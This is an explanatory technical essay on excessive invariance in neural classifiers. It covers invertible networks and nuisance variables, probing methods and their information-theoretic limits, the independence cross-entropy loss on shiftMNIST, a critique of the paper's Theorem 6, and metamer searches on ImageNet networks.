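Metamers are artificial images, so it isn't clear how much we can learn from them about real ones. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* also includes a test that uses only ordinary images. After training the invertible network on MNIST, the researchers trained a second classifier, the nuisance classifier, to identify the digit from the 774 nuisance variables alone.

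The nuisance classifier is a plain network with three layers and 512 ReLU units. It misclassified 34 of MNIST's 10,000 test images (0.34%), compared with 39 (0.39%) for the logits. A difference of five images is too small to show that the ignored variables are the better source of labels, but they are evidently about as good.

On the two spheres, the nuisance classifier and the logit classifier were both perfectly accurate on 100,000 held-out points, but the nuisance classifier didn't have the logit classifier's fault. The paper doesn't report a nuisance classifier for ImageNet.

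### The same label, stored twice

It may seem odd that both parts can predict the digit almost perfectly, given the chain rule from the previous section:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)

If the logits already hold nearly all the information about the label, the last term must be close to zero. But that term measures only what z_n adds once we know the logits. I(y;z_n), the information z_n contains about the label on its own, can be much larger.

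Suppose half the pictures show fire engines and half show ambulances. Every fire engine is red and has a ladder, and every ambulance is white and has none. A classifier uses the color as its logit variable, z_s, and ignores the ladder, z_n. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and either feature removes all of it, so I(y;z_s) = 1 and I(y;z_n) = 1. But I(y;z_n|z_s) = 0, because the ladder adds no information about the label once the color is known.

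In a messier collection, each feature might indicate the right vehicle 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each feature alone then provides 0.53 bits about the vehicle, but the two together provide only 0.74. The ladder adds 0.21 bits to the information from the paint, and its other 0.32 bits are redundant.

We can use the error rates on MNIST to estimate how much the information about the digit in the logits overlaps with that in the nuisance variables z_n. Ten equally common digits have log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty. Fano's inequality gives the least information that a given error rate requires. If we treat the test errors as exact, this minimum is about 3.27 bits for the logits and 3.28 bits for z_n. So z_n adds at most about 0.05 bits about the digit to what the logits provide.

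On images like those in MNIST, then, the classifier loses almost nothing by ignoring z_n. The loss matters when the two sources disagree, as they would for a white fire engine with a ladder. A classifier that relies on color would label it an ambulance, a mistake it could avoid by using the ladder.

The 0.34% error is weaker evidence of a fault in training than it first appears. An untrained invertible network would probably also keep most of what identifies a digit in 774 of its 784 final numbers, where a strong enough classifier could find it. How easily the nuisance classifier found it may be better evidence. This plain three-layer network, reading z_n, had a lower error than LeNet, an early image classifier that reads the pixels and had an error of 1.70% in the same comparison. That suggests the invertible layers had made the digit easier to read, though differences in training could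 also explain the gap. Training the same nuisance classifier on the output of an untrained network would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this.

The example of shapes and colours showed that I(y;z_n) also depends on how the network arranges its nuisance variables. Another arrangement could therefore have raised the nuisance classifier's error without changing any scores.

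### Probing a layer of an ordinary network

The nuisance classifier is a probe, a tool researchers more often use on ordinary networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on the output of each of many layers, without influencing the network itself. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

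Yet no layer can add information about the class. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Instead, the class became easier for a linear classifier to read with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw data. The printout contains more information, but a person could read only the photograph in time to escape the lion.

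The 99% also shows how much a weak probe can miss. The ResNet-50 probes were kept small by averaging each channel over all positions. If this was also done at the input, the first probe received only three numbers, the picture's average red, green and blue, and we could learn almost nothing from its failure about what the pixels contain.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the network's training. In a small MNIST network with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A low probe error in a trained network is therefore informative only when compared with the error in an untrained one.

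A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example. Knowing the property could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the networks' representations.

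The simplified readout removes this uncertainty for the nuisance variables, because they can't affect the logits. But as the two-number example showed, this applies to coordinates of the final representation, not to the input. A probe might find the ladder in z_n while the ladder also affects z_s. The classifier would then ignore the information about the ladder in z_n but still use the ladder's effect on z_s.

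### How powerful should a probe be?

Suppose two nuisance variables, a and b, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is "same" if they are equal and "different" if not. A linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5, but a small ReLU network can learn the rule perfectly. If we tried only the linear probe, we might wrongly conclude that the variables contained no information about the label.

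Alain and Bengio prefer linear probes partly because training one can't get stuck in a false optimum, and partly because a network's own last step is usually linear. Others worry that a powerful probe might learn to do the task itself, so its accuracy would reflect the probe more than the network. Belinkov describes a check for this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label that a probe could learn only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25, so the second is better by this measure despite being less accurate on the real task. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes tended to be more selective than nonlinear ones.

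Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice. If the aim is to measure how much information a representation z has about a label y, one should use the most accurate probe available. The reason is the inequality

I(y;z) ≥ H(y) − (the probe's cross-entropy),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing z. In the example with a and b, H(y) is 1 bit. The linear probe's cross-entropy is also 1 bit, so it shows only that I(y;z) ≥ 0. The ReLU network's cross-entropy can get as close to zero as we like, which raises the limit to 1 bit. A probe that merely memorises its training examples does badly on new ones, so it gives a lower limit, not an inflated one. On this view, a probe that learns the task from the representation has found information that was there.

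Pimentel and colleagues assume that a language model never gives two different sentences the same representation, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues later proved. If so, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence, just as a bijective classifier's output contains exactly as much information about the label as the image. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same amount of grammatical information in every one-to-one network, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing may, in a certain sense, not be well founded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

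Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had proposed such a definition a few months earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of predictors V, such as all linear ones, and measure how far the best achievable cross-entropy falls when those predictors can see z. This drop is the usable information, or V-information. For linear predictors, a and b hold 0 bits of usable information about the label, but the output of a layer that computes |a − b| holds 1 bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. This fits Alain and Bengio's finding that linear classifiers predicted the class better from deeper layers of ResNet-50.

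Much of the dispute is therefore about which question to ask. A powerful probe is better for testing whether a representation contains any information about the label, and a linear probe is better for testing whether a linear readout could use it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons between networks, using the family of predictors to limit how complicated a translation between two representations may be.

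The choice of probe can change how large a loss appears. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) studied an image network trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Such networks usually end in a few extra layers, called the projection head, which researchers discard after training. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe was 52.27% accurate before the head and 37.55% after it, a drop of 14.72 points. A small nonlinear probe fell from 55.46% to 43.56%, a drop of 11.90 points. So the head made some of the class information harder to read but did not erase it. A stronger probe might narrow the gap further, and these figures come from a single trained network.

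For the invertible classifier, the 0.34% error shows that a three-layer network can read the digit from z_n. We don't know whether a linear probe could. Success on new images is good evidence that z_n contains the label, but failure is harder to interpret. Training the network with an extra penalty meant to remove the label from z_n raised the nuisance classifier's error to 27.70%, but some of that rise could in principle come from the label becoming harder to read rather than being removed.

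### What z_n adds, and what named concepts leave out

Pimentel and colleagues also measure how much a representation adds to a simpler version of itself. They compare a language model's representation of a word in its sentence with a representation of the word alone. The difference, which they call the gain, is

I(y;z) − I(y;c(z)) = I(y;z|c(z)),

where c is the function that simplifies z. For part-of-speech labels, their estimate for the full representation exceeded the one for the word alone in only five of eleven languages, which suggests that the word by itself usually reveals its part of speech.

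If c keeps only the logits of an invertible classifier, the gain equals I(y;z_n|z_s). One could estimate it by training one probe on all of z and another on z_s, then subtracting the first cross-entropy from the second. Each cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the conditional entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low, and can even be negative, although the true gain never is.

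*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) applied the same kind of measurement to networks built to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model has a separate component for each named concept, such as an object's colour, and predicts the class from those components. Training only requires that each concept can be read from its component, so a component could contain the entire image and still meet the requirement, even though users hope it represents only its concept.

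They call everything in the image outside the list of concepts a nuisance, even if it helps with the task. This differs from both earlier meanings of the word. For each nuisance, they trained one probe to predict it from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts plus the network's representation. They report the second probe's improvement over the first as a share of the initial uncertainty about the nuisance.

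In Shapes3D, one of their datasets of computer-generated scenes, the task was to name the object's shape. The scene's orientation was not a named concept and was irrelevant to the shape, but the concept bottleneck model's representation still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about it, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network. On MPI3D, another collection of controlled images, the bottleneck model also retained less information about an irrelevant position than the ordinary network did, removing 7.4% of the uncertainty compared with 11.3%.

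Adding a penalty on information beyond the concepts reduced all these figures to 0.0%, at least as measured by the probes. At its strongest setting, the penalty also reduced accuracy on Shapes3D from 100% to 30.1%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard this drop as a defect, because the named concepts don't determine the shape and the earlier accuracy relied on other information. On CIFAR-10, where the concepts are more informative about the class, accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 70.5%.

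These probes measure the information a representation contains beyond a list of concepts that people chose, so they work for any network. Unlike z_n, this extra information shares components with the concepts, and the model's prediction can depend on it.

### How much of its input each layer keeps

Spiridonov and colleagues didn't have to choose a label or a concept to measure what each layer of their nine ImageNet networks lost. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. They took one such patch from each of 40,000 images, ran it through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to turn the output back into the patch. They then tested the decoder on 8,000 other images. Their measure is

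R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches),

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always answers with the average patch. Unlike reconstructing a whole image from a deep layer, this shows what a single layer loses.

The effect of compression is clear in ResNet-50, where four layers of identical size scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second layer's input varied in far fewer directions than the others' inputs, so the same number of outputs could capture more of it. The ResNet-50 layers that increase the number of channels kept almost everything at every depth.

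Replacing each layer's weights with random ones and feeding it the same patches shows what training contributes. In 10 of 13 networks (the nine, plus four trained on small images), the trained weights preserved less than the random ones on average. But the differences were mostly slight, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a small ResNet, with −0.003 in ResNet-50. This gives little support to the idea that trained layers discard much more of their input than untrained ones.

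Probe capacity matters here too. In layers that compress their input, a wider nonlinear decoder often recovered more information, so the scores are lower limits on what those layers retain. The difference between trained and random weights was more stable, keeping the same sign in 18 of 20 cases when the widest decoder replaced the linear one.

R² also gives more weight to whatever varies most. If a patch varies in two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, recovering only the first gives an R² of 0.9, and recovering only the second gives 0.1. The second direction might be the one that distinguishes a fire engine from an ambulance, so the relevant detail can be lost even when R² is high. In a ResNet, information that a convolution loses may still reach later layers through the skip connection around it.

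### Replacing the "nuisance" part of a language model

Testing whether a network uses some information requires changing that information and seeing what happens to the output. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, did this in nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using a swap that resembles metameric sampling.

They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has a starting sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", 20 paraphrases of it, and 20 sentences with a different meaning. They recorded the model's internal state at the last word and looked for directions in which this state varies a lot when the meaning changes but little under paraphrasing. They call the part of the state in these directions invariant and everything else nuisance. If the split were clean, replacing a sentence's nuisance part with that of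 a paraphrase should hardly affect the model's predictions for the next word.

They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With natural logarithms, changing a 50:50 prediction to 75:25 gives a divergence of 0.14, and changing it to 64:36 gives 0.04.

| Part replaced | Taken from a paraphrase | Taken from a sentence with another meaning |
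|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 0.118–0.149 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Invariant | 0.034–0.052 | 0.337–0.427 |

The ranges cover the nine models. As intended, replacing the invariant part changed the predictions much more when the new part came from a sentence with a different meaning. But replacing the nuisance part with one from a paraphrase changed the predictions about three times as much as replacing the invariant part did. The effect of replacing the nuisance part was also about the same whether or not the new part came from a sentence with the same meaning.

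Dasgupta and colleagues call the effect limited compared with that of a change in meaning, and suggest that the nuisance part still contains some meaning along with the wording. Another possible explanation is that the next word depends on wording as well as meaning, so a paraphrase's style may be useful for predicting it. The later layers may also be reacting to a mixed state that no sentence would produce.

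In the invertible classifier, the equivalent swap can't change the logits, and the open question is what z_n contains. Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, chose their nuisance part because it contained the variation between paraphrases, and they had to test whether the model used it.

Finding out whether a particular classifier ignores ladders would take more than one of these methods. A probe on z_n could find the ladder in variables that certainly have no effect on the scores, but only in a network built with the simplified readout. In a standard network, a probe could test whether the ladder is still readable at a given layer, and Spiridonov and colleagues' method could show which layers lose the most detail of any kind. To learn whether the ladder itself affects the scores, we would have to add or remove it in the picture and change nothing else.

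## Training the label out of the ignored variables

On MNIST, the nuisance variables z_n identify the digit as well as the logits do, but the classifier ignores them. If ordinary training causes this, a different loss might fix it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* proposes the independence cross-entropy loss, which penalizes information about the label in z_n. Its results test whether inspecting a classifier this way can lead to a better one.

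### Why ordinary training leaves the label behind

Lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(y;z_s), so the logits must contain enough information about the label, but including the same information twice doesn't reduce the loss. If colour alone separates the fire engines from the ambulances, information about the ladder can stay in z_n.

If colour and ladder each mislead one time in ten, the ladder adds information, and using it lowers the network's cross-entropy loss. The problem arises only with cues that are redundant in the training images but disagree in later ones.

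Cross-entropy doesn't specify which of two redundant cues a network should use. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained networks on artificial images that each contained two cues, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and tested them on images whose cues indicated different classes. The networks relied more on cues that covered more pixels and varied less from image to image. With those factors controlled, they showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

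### A game between two classifiers

The new loss adds the nuisance classifier to training as an opponent. If p is the probability that the logits give the correct class, and q the probability that the nuisance classifier gives it after reading z_n, the loss for one image is

L = −log p + log q.

Training adjusts the invertible network's weights to lower L and the nuisance classifier's weights to raise it. Suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, L = 0.11 − 0.22 = −0.11. If the network rearranges z_n so that the nuisance classifier does no better than chance among ten digits, q falls to 0.1 and L to 0.11 − 2.30 = −2.19. Further training adjusts the nuisance classifier to detect any remaining trace of the digit, and the network to remove it from z_n.

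An ordinary network could win this game by discarding the information about the ladder, but a bijective network preserves all the information in its input. Training can therefore either move the information about the label into z_s, as the researchers want, or store it so that z_n reveals the label only in combination with z_s.

The nuisance classifier also keeps training while the network trains against it. Like any probe, it gives only a lower bound on I(y;z_n), so pushing the bound to zero achieves little if the classifier is weak. Training the classifier brings the bound closer to the true value, so the method depends on keeping the classifier strong throughout.

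The researchers add a likelihood term to stabilise training and encourage z_s and z_n to be independent. It gives each nuisance variable a bell curve with a learned centre and width, and rewards the network when the variables fall where their curves are high. The network could increase this reward by squeezing every variable towards the centre of its curve, so the term also rewards it for expanding volume. Suppose a variable's squared values average 4, its curve is the standard bell curve, and the network multiplies the variable by a. The average reward is then −2a² + ln a, plus a constant. This is highest at a = 1/2, where the values are as spread out as the curve. The curves are the same for every image, so they fit badly if the "3"s and the "7"s form separate clusters in z_n.

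### Swaps that change only the style

On MNIST, the new loss did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The logits misclassified 0.38% of test digits, compared with 0.39% before. The nuisance classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.70%.

Under ordinary training, combining the logits of a "3" with the nuisance variables of a "7" produced a picture of a "7". After training with the new loss, the same swap produces a "3", and the "7" affects only its style. This is the clearest sign that the new loss had a real effect. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of reading notes on the paper, points out that the results for the new loss are limited to MNIST. We don't know whether it would work on photographs, where z_n has 149,528 coordinates.

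A nuisance classifier with an error rate of 27.70% is right 72.30% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, z_n must therefore still hold at least 1.59 of the possible 3.32 bits of information about the digit, which is enough to narrow ten digits down to about three.

Some of that may be harmless. A "1" needs less ink than an "8", so even a variable that recorded only the amount of ink would help predict the digit. But style alone seems unlikely to identify 72% of digits. The network may also have kept traces of the digit that barely affect the picture, which a probe can use even if people don't see them.

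### Can the opponent certify its own defeat?

The nuisance classifier's failure is weak evidence about what z_n contains, because the network was trained to make it fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested this problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets, for example to predict sentiment, while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation. The networks were also trained to make the adversary fail, which seemed to work. In one run meant to hide race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

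They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results:

| Main task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
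| Mentions of other users | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed hardly any of the gender and age information that a new classifier could read, even though the adversary's accuracy was close to chance. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, found an even fuller recovery. Their network predicted from pictures whether block towers would fall. It had learned to rely on a misleading cue, whether each block would balance on the one below if nothing were on top of it. They trained the network against a probe for this cue, then froze the network and kept training the probe. The probe's performance recovered completely, to the level it reached on a network that had not been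 trained against it. They conclude that the network had kept the information and only made it hard to reach by constantly changing its representation.

The training still raised accuracy from 66% to 88% on towers where the cue points the wrong way. This kind of game can therefore change what a classifier relies on without removing the information from its representation, so we have to judge the two effects separately.

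Later work also found that information can often be recovered after training to hide it. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) describes a "de-censoring" step that makes attributes much easier to infer after adversarial training. The step helped less against a method that also removes information about the input in general, but an invertible network retains all the information in its input. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), even a simple linear probe, logistic regression, recovered considerable information about attributes that training was meant to suppress.

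How far this undermines the 27.70% error rate depends on which nuisance classifier produced it. The paper's caption calls the classifier "independently trained", which suggests a new probe rather than the one used in the adversarial training. A new probe would be better evidence, but it still couldn't show that all label information is gone from z_n, since a stronger probe might do better. The best possible classifier on z_n has an error rate of at most 27.70%, and perhaps far lower.

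The nuisance classifier's error was higher on the training images, at 40.21%, even though probes usually do better on the images they trained on. The network had probably learned to remove information about the digit from the nuisance variables for those particular images, and did so less well for new ones. Elazar and Goldberg saw the same pattern when their new classifier's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets outside the network's training set.

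### Taking away a planted cue

The researchers built two versions of MNIST, together called shiftMNIST, to test whether the repaired classifier does better when one of two cues that predict the class in training stops predicting it at test time. In the binary version, every training image has one extra bright pixel whose position gives the class, and the test images don't have this pixel. In the textured version, each digit class has its own background texture during training, but the test images have randomly assigned textures. In either version, a classifier can label every training image correctly without using the digit.

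| Change at test time | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Same network, new loss | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel removed | 57.09% | 34.73% | 22.36 points |
| Texture randomised | 73.71% | 59.99% | 13.72 points |

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* measures its main reported gains against an ordinary ResNet, which did worse than either invertible network, so part of those gains comes from the change of architecture. The paper's table also lists a "difference" of 38.33 that doesn't match its error rates. The fairer comparison above still shows a clear improvement, but it can't separate the effect of the game from that of the likelihood term.

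The remaining errors mean different things in the two tests. With random textures, the digit and the texture usually correspond to different labels, and nothing in training indicates which one people care about. Shen, Li and Liu (2019) argue in *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow* that the best accuracy to expect is therefore around 50%. More exactly, the two cues match by chance on a tenth of the images, so a classifier that follows each cue half the time on the rest gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the digits right. An error of 59.99% is 15 points higher than this classifier's 45%.

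When the pixel is missing, it cannot conflict with the digit, and a classifier that had learned both cues could still use the digit. Most of the 34.73% error therefore comes from failing to learn the digit cue adequately.

Other researchers have confirmed the problem more than the fix. Wolff and Wolff trained a ResNet-20 on the binary version, and it too failed on digits without the pixel. (They quote the original accuracy as 13%, which is close to the textured result, not the binary one.) They then repeated the experiment using only the training digits closest to their class average. When trained on the closest 5%, the network classified ordinary test digits fairly accurately and relied much less on the pixel. The loss and architecture had not changed, so how much a classifier ignores also depends on how varied its training images are.

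Shen and colleagues compared their method with the new loss on the textured version, but the 40.01% accuracy they give for the invertible network is the original 59.99% error restated. Their method trains an ordinary convolutional network with an added reward for preserving information from one layer to the next. Without that reward, the network got about 12% of digits right. With it, accuracy rose to 54.54%, very close to what the network would get if it treated the cues equally. But they chose that version of the network by its accuracy on validation images with random textures, so they used knowledge of the shift. When they chose by texture accuracy instead, the network got only 31.78% of digits right.

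### What Theorem 6 proves

The paper backs the new loss with a theorem about such shifts. Let D be the training distribution and Adv the shifted one. The theorem has three premises:

1. The nuisance variables hold no information about the label in training: I_D(y;z_n) = 0.
2. The shift doesn't increase this information: I_Adv(y;z_n) ≤ I_D(y;z_n).
3. There is no synergy after the shift, meaning that z_n tells us no more about the label once we know z_s than it does alone: I_Adv(y;z_n|z_s) ≤ I_Adv(y;z_n).

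The proof starts from the chain rule and uses the premises in reverse order:

I_Adv(y;x) = I_Adv(y;z_s) + I_Adv(y;z_n|z_s)
≤ I_Adv(y;z_s) + I_Adv(y;z_n)
≤ I_Adv(y;z_s) + I_D(y;z_n)
= I_Adv(y;z_s)

The network computes z_s from x, so z_s can't hold more information about the label than x does. The two sides must therefore be equal, which gives I_Adv(y;z_s) = I_Adv(y;x). After the shift, the logits hold all the information in the image about the label.

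The printed theorem instead equates I_Adv(y;z_s) with I_D(y;x), the information in the *training* images, even in the paper's latest version, from July 2020. This can't be right in general. Suppose the shift blurs every image into uniform grey. Then x holds no information about the label, and neither does any part of z, so premises 2 and 3 hold. If premise 1 held in training, the printed theorem would imply that the logits still identify the digit on a grey image. The statement needs either Adv in place of D, as in the proof, or a fourth premise that the shift leaves the total information unchanged. The error matters little on shiftMNIST, because the digits stay readable.

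The premises are harder to satisfy. As *Adversarial Examples* observes, information can't be negative, so the first two together force I_Adv(y;z_n) to be exactly zero, which the notes call "a strong constraint". On MNIST, the first premise already fails by at least 1.59 bits. A weaker form of the proof still shows that if z_n holds ε bits about the label in training, the logits lose at most ε bits after the shift. But since ε is at least 1.59 on MNIST, the most this can guarantee is that the logits keep 1.73 of the 3.32 bits.

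Even perfect success in training wouldn't guarantee the other two premises. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and each image contains a digit and a cue that always match in training. A network could use the cue as its logit variable z_s and set z_n to indicate whether the digit and the cue differ. This mapping is invertible because the cue and z_n together determine the digit. The digit and the cue never differ in training, so z_n is constant. It therefore holds no information about the label and is independent of z_s, yet the classifier ignores the digit completely.

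If we set the cue to 0 in every image, z_n, which records whether the digit and the cue differ, becomes a copy of the digit. It then carries 1 bit about the label instead of 0, so premise 2 fails. If we randomise the cue instead, z_n alone carries no information about the digit, but z_n and the cue together determine it, so premise 3 fails. shiftMNIST makes these same two changes. The new loss therefore doesn't force a network to use the digit, although networks trained with it often did so in the experiments.

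The theorem also guarantees only that z_s holds information about the label, not that the classifier is accurate. Suppose a network for the textured digits adds 10 to the logit of the texture's class and 9 to the logit of the digit's class. In training images, the texture and the digit have the same class, so both amounts go to the same logit. On a test image of a "3" with the texture of the "7"s, logit 7 is 10 and logit 3 is 9. We can read the digit from these logits without error, so z_s holds all the information the theorem guarantees, but the classifier picks the highest logit and answers "7".

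## Finding same-score images in ordinary networks by search

Swapping nuisance variables requires an invertible network, and few classifiers in use are invertible. With an ordinary network, we can search for same-score images instead. We start from some image, compare its activations with the target image's, and repeatedly adjust the pixels to shrink the difference. This resembles training, except that we change the pixels and keep the weights fixed.

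### Following the gradient

The earlier two-number example, with the logit x₂ + x₁², shows how this works. A has a logit of 3, and we start from B = (3, 0), whose logit is 9. We want to reduce the mismatch (x₂ + x₁² − 3)². Its gradient, which is how fast the mismatch grows with each input, is (72, 12) at B. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, (3, 0) becomes (2.28, −0.12), which has a logit of 5.08. Later steps settle near (1.80, −0.24), where the logit is 3.

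The swap gave a different point, (3, −6), with the same logit. The search ends much closer to B because it stops once the logits match. If we start from (0, 0) instead, the search ends at (0, 3). All three points belong to A's pre-image, so which one we find depends on the method and the starting point.

### What an image prior adds

With 150,528 pixel values, a search from noise tends to end in noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, therefore added an image prior, a penalty on pictures that look unnatural. Leaving out a scaling factor, their method minimises

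‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x),

where Φ(x) is the list of activations for the image x, and Φ₀ is the target list. R_α adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, after subtracting their mean, which keeps them in a normal range. R_V penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2).

The exponent β affects how the resulting image looks. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in three equal steps (3 × 1/3). With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the three steps falls to 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes, while β = 2 removed them but blurred the edges.

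We can add a simple prior, λ(x₁² + x₂²), to the two-number example. If λ is tiny, the prior only affects which matching input is best, and the solution is (1.58, 0.5), the point nearest to (0, 0) among those with a logit of 3. If λ = 1, the prior is strong enough to pull the solution away from a match, to (1.41, 0.5), whose logit is only 2.5.

The same happened with real photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each layer of a network like AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, for 100 images. They divided the remaining mismatch by the average distance between two images' activations.

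| Weight of the smoothness prior, λ_V | Mismatch at the first layer | Mismatch at the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 8.5% |

For the deepest layers they chose the strongest prior because it gave the most recognisable pictures. With a much weaker prior, the activations still matched very accurately, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

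Several searches for the same 1,000 logits gave different pictures. For a photograph of a flamingo, some contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The pictures reconstructed from the deepest layers lacked detail, and Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the network captures "just a sketch of the objects". But the prior used in the search also removes detail, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the network.

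### Matching the scores of a ResNet

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes a prior-free search on ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The researchers took one image's logits as the target, then changed the pixels of other images to minimise the mean squared difference over all 1,000 logits. They set no limit on how far the pixels could move and used 3,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel.

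Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass, so finding one image in about 3,000 steps takes about 6,000 passes. The invertible network needs only two forward passes and one inverse pass. The two methods produced images that looked alike, but the ResNet's scores matched only approximately, and the paper doesn't report the remaining mismatch.

We should expect an ordinary network to have many same-score images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. Near a typical input with d values, the inputs with the same output form a set of dimension d − r, where r is the rank of the network's local derivative (the number of independent directions in which the output can change). For an image with 150,528 values and a network with 1,000 logits, r is at most 1,000, so the set has at least 149,528 dimensions. The simplified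 readout ignores exactly 149,528 coordinates.

The search found same-score images close to almost any photograph, so the behaviour isn't unique to invertible networks. As with the earlier metamers, we can't tell whether the ResNet is insensitive to the object or a faint pattern cancels the network's response to it.

### Metamers that people can't recognise

When the search starts from noise, the resulting image contains no traces of a starting photograph. In 2023, Feather, Leclerc, Madry and McDermott used this method to generate metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations in a network layer as a given natural image. They did this for successive layers of more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 classes. According to Xu and colleagues, people could still recognize some of the metamers from early layers. Those from late layers looked like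 noise, and accuracy fell nearly to chance, which is about 6% with 16 classes. Metamers of speech from two word-recognition networks gave a similar result.

Of the remedies Feather and her co-authors tried, adversarial training made metamers the most recognisable, though it didn't close the gap with human perception. This method trains a network on images altered to fool it, so that small changes no longer affect its decision.

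*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used Feather's code to repeat the procedure on 120 photographs from 12 classes. Other networks, rather than people, classified the objects, and chance accuracy was 8.3%.

| Network that the metamers match | Layer | Accuracy of standard networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | middle | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | late | 31.0% | 12.1% |
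| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | middle | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | late | 99.4% | 99.0% |

However, the late-layer search on the standard network seems to have largely failed. Its metamers were on average 357 units from the original photographs in that layer's activations, while two photographs of the same class were 385 units apart. For the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The 31.0% and 12.1% may therefore partly reflect poor matches instead of invariance. The metamers shown to people in 2023 did not necessarily have the same problem, but these distances show why researchers should report how closely their metamers match the originals.

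As with speckle, even a perfect match that looks like noise would be weak evidence of a fault. The difference between the two kinds of ResNet is more informative, because the same search ends in recognisable pictures for one and not the other, even though both have enormous pre-images.

### Looking far from the original

A metamer search can stop once the activations match. Stretch-and-Squeeze, introduced in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead looks for images that differ as much as possible from a reference, either in their pixels or in an earlier layer's activations. At the same time, it tries to keep one output, such as the logit for "cup", near its original value.

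The method uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. In each of up to 500 rounds, it proposes 50 images, ranks them on both aims, and uses the best 30% to guide the next round. Since it needs only the responses to each image, it could in principle work on a network with secret weights or on neurons in an animal's brain.

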